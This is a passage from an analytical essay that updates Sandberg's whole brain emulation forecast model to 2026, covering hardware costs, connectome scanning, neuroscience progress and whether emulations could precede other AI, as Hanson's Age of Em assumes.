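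In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014, cited by Hanson as 2013) ask whether emulation is plausible by 2063. They count four necessary technologies, adding a simulated body and environment to the three that Hanson and Sandberg use. Their deadline is a year before the median in version 1.2 of Sandberg's model, so the model gives emulation a chance of just under 40% by then, with the failures included.

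Hanson's scenario also requires ems to arrive before other AI can do most human work. Judging by the rate of progress he saw at the time, Hanson expected other AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems appeared, so em labour would be in high demand for a substantial period. AI progress since 2016 has made this premise much harder to defend. Sandberg's model does not include other forms of AI, so its dates cannot support the claim that emulation comes first.

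## How the assumptions look in 2026

Evidence since 2014 mostly moves Sandberg's hardware date earlier. It does much less to move the dates for scanning and neuroscience, which now look like the more probable bottlenecks.

### Computing demand and hardware

The Roadmap's estimate of 10²² FLOPS for level 5 may be far too high. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, takes a lower figure from the data behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Their more realistic reference model divides each neuron into five compartments and needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS to run in real time, about 700 times less. If computing improves tenfold every 5.6 years, the lower requirement would be met about 16 years earlier (log₁₀ 700 ≈ 2.85, and 2.85 × 5.6 ≈ 16).

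Both estimates assume 10,000 time-steps per second. The Roadmap has 10¹⁵ compartments that each take 1,000 operations per step, while 98% of the newer model's computation goes to 170 trillion synapses that each take about eight operations per step. Having fewer parts accounts for a factor of six, and the simpler arithmetic for a factor of about 125. Most of the 16 years therefore comes from a choice about how to model a synapse, and nobody has yet shown that eight operations are enough.

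The less computationally demanding model also leaves out most learning. Its synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds after use but never change permanently, so the emulation could not form lasting memories. By the memo's estimate, adding long-term learning would roughly double the computation, or raise it about fivefold if the model has to track calcium in every synapse in fine detail. That would delay the hardware by only two to four years. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the rules by which synapses change.

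Hardware prices have roughly kept to the trend. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain models use, and rents for about $2 an hour. If three years' rent stands in for the purchase price, a dollar buys about 1,300 MFLOPS. The plain exponential in the earlier worked example (1 MIPS per dollar in 2007, tenfold every 5.6 years) gives about 2,500 for 2026. The chip is therefore less than two years behind, even though its rent also covers electricity and the owner's profit.

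Sandberg's own exponential variant looks too pessimistic by this standard. To reach its median of 2115 from the same starting point, computing would have to improve so slowly that a dollar bought only about 30 MIPS in 2026. Even if the suspected error in the units is real, the figure is only about 370. Today's prices can't settle Hanson's complaint about a permanent floor, though, because the median ceiling on Nordhaus's data is still about 500,000 times higher than what a dollar buys now.

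Memory has turned out to matter more than Sandberg expected when he left it out of the model. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits on mammal-sized brain simulations are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips. In the largest attempt so far, described by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for AI. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, mainly because the chips were waiting for data from one another. The team also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

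Better software could skip nearly all the computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times per second. The memo's central estimate for such a program, with learning included, is 20,000 H100s per emulation. At the three-year price, they cost about $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's budget range. If the estimate is right, the best-funded projects in his model could already afford the hardware. But the estimate assumes that the program can discard many weak synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model. It also comes from an appendix that the memo's author left mostly to an AI model, so it deserves some caution.

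Sandberg's billion-dollar ceiling is low by the standards of the AI industry, which now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the hardware date forward by 5.6 years. But very little of the AI industry's money goes to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on its goals, and annual funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars, according to the memo. That is close to the middle of Sandberg's range, but it has to cover all of the field's expenses, while his range covers only computers.

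### Scanning

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fruit fly's whole brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the map, which has more neurons than any earlier brain map. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

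Work on mammals is much less advanced. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. Proofreading means correcting places where software has split one neuron or merged two. It takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, attributed more than 95% of the cost of a connectome to proofreading. Its figures for a mouse, adapted from a Wellcome Trust report, were $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

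This cost is falling quickly. According to Schons, a Google system called PATHFINDER, trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognise what a real one looks like, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, the cost would fall to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio takes a different approach, making each neuron easier to trace by giving it its own combination of proteins, like a colour code. With these advances, Schons thinks a complete mouse brain map might take five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere in the same article he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions.

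Expansion microscopy could also make the imaging cheaper. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that expands it up to about twentyfold in each direction, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, which reveals some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. The memo compares what each method would need for one human brain.

| Method | Microscope-years | Rough cost |
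|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, speed demonstrated so far | 900,000 | not given |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

Nobody has built the system in the last row. It combines two existing techniques. The one that prepares the tissue has worked on a sample of a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and a human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. HigherGov, a database of government grants, lists a project to test whether this technique works on pieces larger than one cubic millimetre. Schons estimates that, at current equipment prices, the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, which is close to the first row.

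Sandberg's model leaves out these costs, although even the cheapest option costs four times his largest computing budget. He expected scanning to take about as long as the Human Genome Project, which Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), describes as an $8 billion investment. The comparison is reasonable if the faster optics work. If they don't, a ten-year scan would need about 19,000 electron microscopes running continuously and would cost roughly twelve times as much as the genome project. Storage would add to the cost, because the raw images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, a few per cent of the world's digital storage.

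Specialists disagree about how discouraging this is. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2025) quoted Collman, a researcher who saw the barriers to mapping a mouse brain starting to fall but said of mapping a human brain, "We are not going there anytime soon."

### Whether serious research has started

In Sandberg's model, serious research, meaning an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, starts between 2014 and 2044, or in 2029 on average. The closest candidate so far is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. NINDS, the institute for neurological disorders, lists eleven grants under the programme, including several for electron microscopy of the whole mouse brain. But the programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The Stanford "digital twin" project that The Transmitter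 covered clearly doesn't qualify, because its methods cannot resolve single neurons.

A reasonable test of whether the scanning effort in Sandberg's model has started would be whether a funded facility has a schedule for imaging an entire mammalian brain at the resolution of synapses. A stricter test would require a human brain. If BRAIN CONNECTS counts as the start, the model gives an average date of about 2035 for the first human scan, only two years after the programme hopes to be ready to scan a whole mouse brain. Either the effort has not started yet, or Sandberg's scanning times are too short.

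If research has not started by the end of 2026, the remaining window runs from 2027 to 2044, and the average start moves to about 2035. Scanning and neuroscience then both arrive about six years later on average. The delay isn't surprising, since the original window gave a 57% chance that research would not have started by now. The window's fixed end is the weak point, because there is no particular reason why research must start by 2044. If the chance of a start were instead the same every year, with an average wait of 15 years, the expected start would now be about 2042.

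The earlier example with a $30 million budget shows how the changes combine. It had hardware ready in 2055, scanning in 2041 and neuroscience in 2054. Using a brain model that needs less computation moves hardware to 2039. Starting in 2035 instead of 2029 moves scanning to 2047 and neuroscience to 2060. Emulation therefore arrives in 2060, five years later, even though the hardware is ready 16 years earlier. The overshoot changes far more than the arrival date, since a million dollars would buy about 200 emulations on arrival, compared with a thirtieth of one in the original example.

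### Neuroscience

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Its most advanced model, BAAIWorm, has a simulated body and reproduces basic crawling, but its synapses are fixed and it cannot learn. For the fruit fly, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons in 2024 and correctly predicted activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Most of the model stayed inactive during these tests, and it did not fly, court or learn. In mice, a leading model covers about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex, with much of the wiring inferred from statistics.

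Andregg (2026) made a much larger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announcing that his firm, Eon Systems, had connected Shiu's type of brain model to a simulated fly body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy". Two weeks later, other researchers showed in *The digital sphinx* that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A reviewer of the study described it as a reduction to triviality, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can learn to walk convincingly whatever its wiring. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed definitions and validation standards.

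The sphinx result shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. Shiu's predictions about particular circuits still stand, so the result doesn't show that fly wiring is uninformative. A better test would compare the model's internal activity with recordings from the same animal, including its responses when an experimenter switches chosen neurons on or off.

Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment that had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best results cover about half of a worm's neurons and 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Mouse recordings reach only 1 or 2%, and Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may take until late this century, if it ever happens. Researchers modeling large brains will therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They could learn the rules for doing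 so from small animals, and in 2026 Januszewski and Jain's team released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva.

The memo follows Sandberg's suggestion to break this problem into parts, dividing it by timescale. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, and they can check their models against recordings. They don't have as good an understanding of how its synapses change over hours or days, and the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can follow the same ones over time. Many drugs and small genetic differences affect memory and mood by acting on the mechanisms that change synapses. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes might therefore start out coherent but gradually come to resemble a drugged version of the original person.

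One way to find the rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure the changes. A million such measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but no one knows how many are needed. There is still no good reason to narrow Sandberg's 30-year spread for neuroscience.

### Newer forecasts

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years in the human case, which would move the latest date to nearly 2100.

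Sandberg's median of 2064 lies well inside this range, but the two estimates are for different things. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains and represent no particular person, whereas the Roadmap defines emulation as a copy of one particular brain. An emulation of a particular person would presumably come later than Schons's date. His estimate also depends on success with a smaller animal, so it is a conditional forecast, as Sandberg's is.

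Summaries of Sandberg's result can easily obscure its condition. An online bibliography summarizes the paper as finding "a significant chance" of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible. A reader could take "feasible" to mean only that brains are computable and scannable, and miss that the date also excludes scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough.

### AI and the order of arrival

Sandberg's model has no term for AI that speeds up research, although PATHFINDER is already an example. Suppose that neuroscience would be ready in 2060 at the normal pace, and that AI makes research ten times faster from 2035. The remaining 25 years of work would then take two and a half, finishing in mid-2037. But if ten of those years are physical work that AI cannot speed up, the work would take eleven and a half years and finish in 2046. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the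 result depends more on how much of the work is physical than on how capable the AI is.

Schons expects this share to be large. He thinks AI will greatly accelerate some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of interdependent stages, many limited by chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also stresses physical limits, but estimates a much shorter delay. The author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Emulation would then take at least about another year.

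The argument is that several steps have to happen in order. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. A project would then have to test the whole method on at least one mouse before scanning a human, because scanning destroys the brain and a team that missed an important molecule could not scan it again. Preparing the human tissue takes several weeks no matter how many machines are available, and finishing the imaging within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and at least a thousand workers. Six months in total would be very optimistic, and more than a year is more likely.

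The memo's delay is shorter than Schons's partly because the memo assumes that AI well beyond human abilities would remove every bottleneck that isn't physical. Its six-month figure also assumes that somebody spends around $10 billion to run the final scan as much in parallel as possible, and that everything works the first time. The longer figure allows for something going wrong. A cautious team might test monkeys before people, and checking that an emulation stays sane over months would take months unless the emulation can run faster than real time.

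On either view, emulation would probably arrive after AI that can do most human work. Hanson's scenario in *The Age of Em* requires emulation to come first. The best digital worm can barely crawl, whereas language models had already surpassed people in many cognitive tasks by 2025, according to Schons, and have improved considerably since then.

Ems would also be expensive workers. At 20,000 chips and $2 per chip-hour, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. An AI model can draft a short memo for a few cents. Computing will get cheaper by the time emulation arrives, but that will make other AI cheaper too. There might still be demand for ems where the work requires a particular person, but Hanson's economy depends on demand for their labour in general. For ems to come first now, AI development would probably have to stall or governments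 would have to stop it for a long time. The memo gives a rough estimate of 1% for the chance that the world agrees on such a halt and also finds ems useful.
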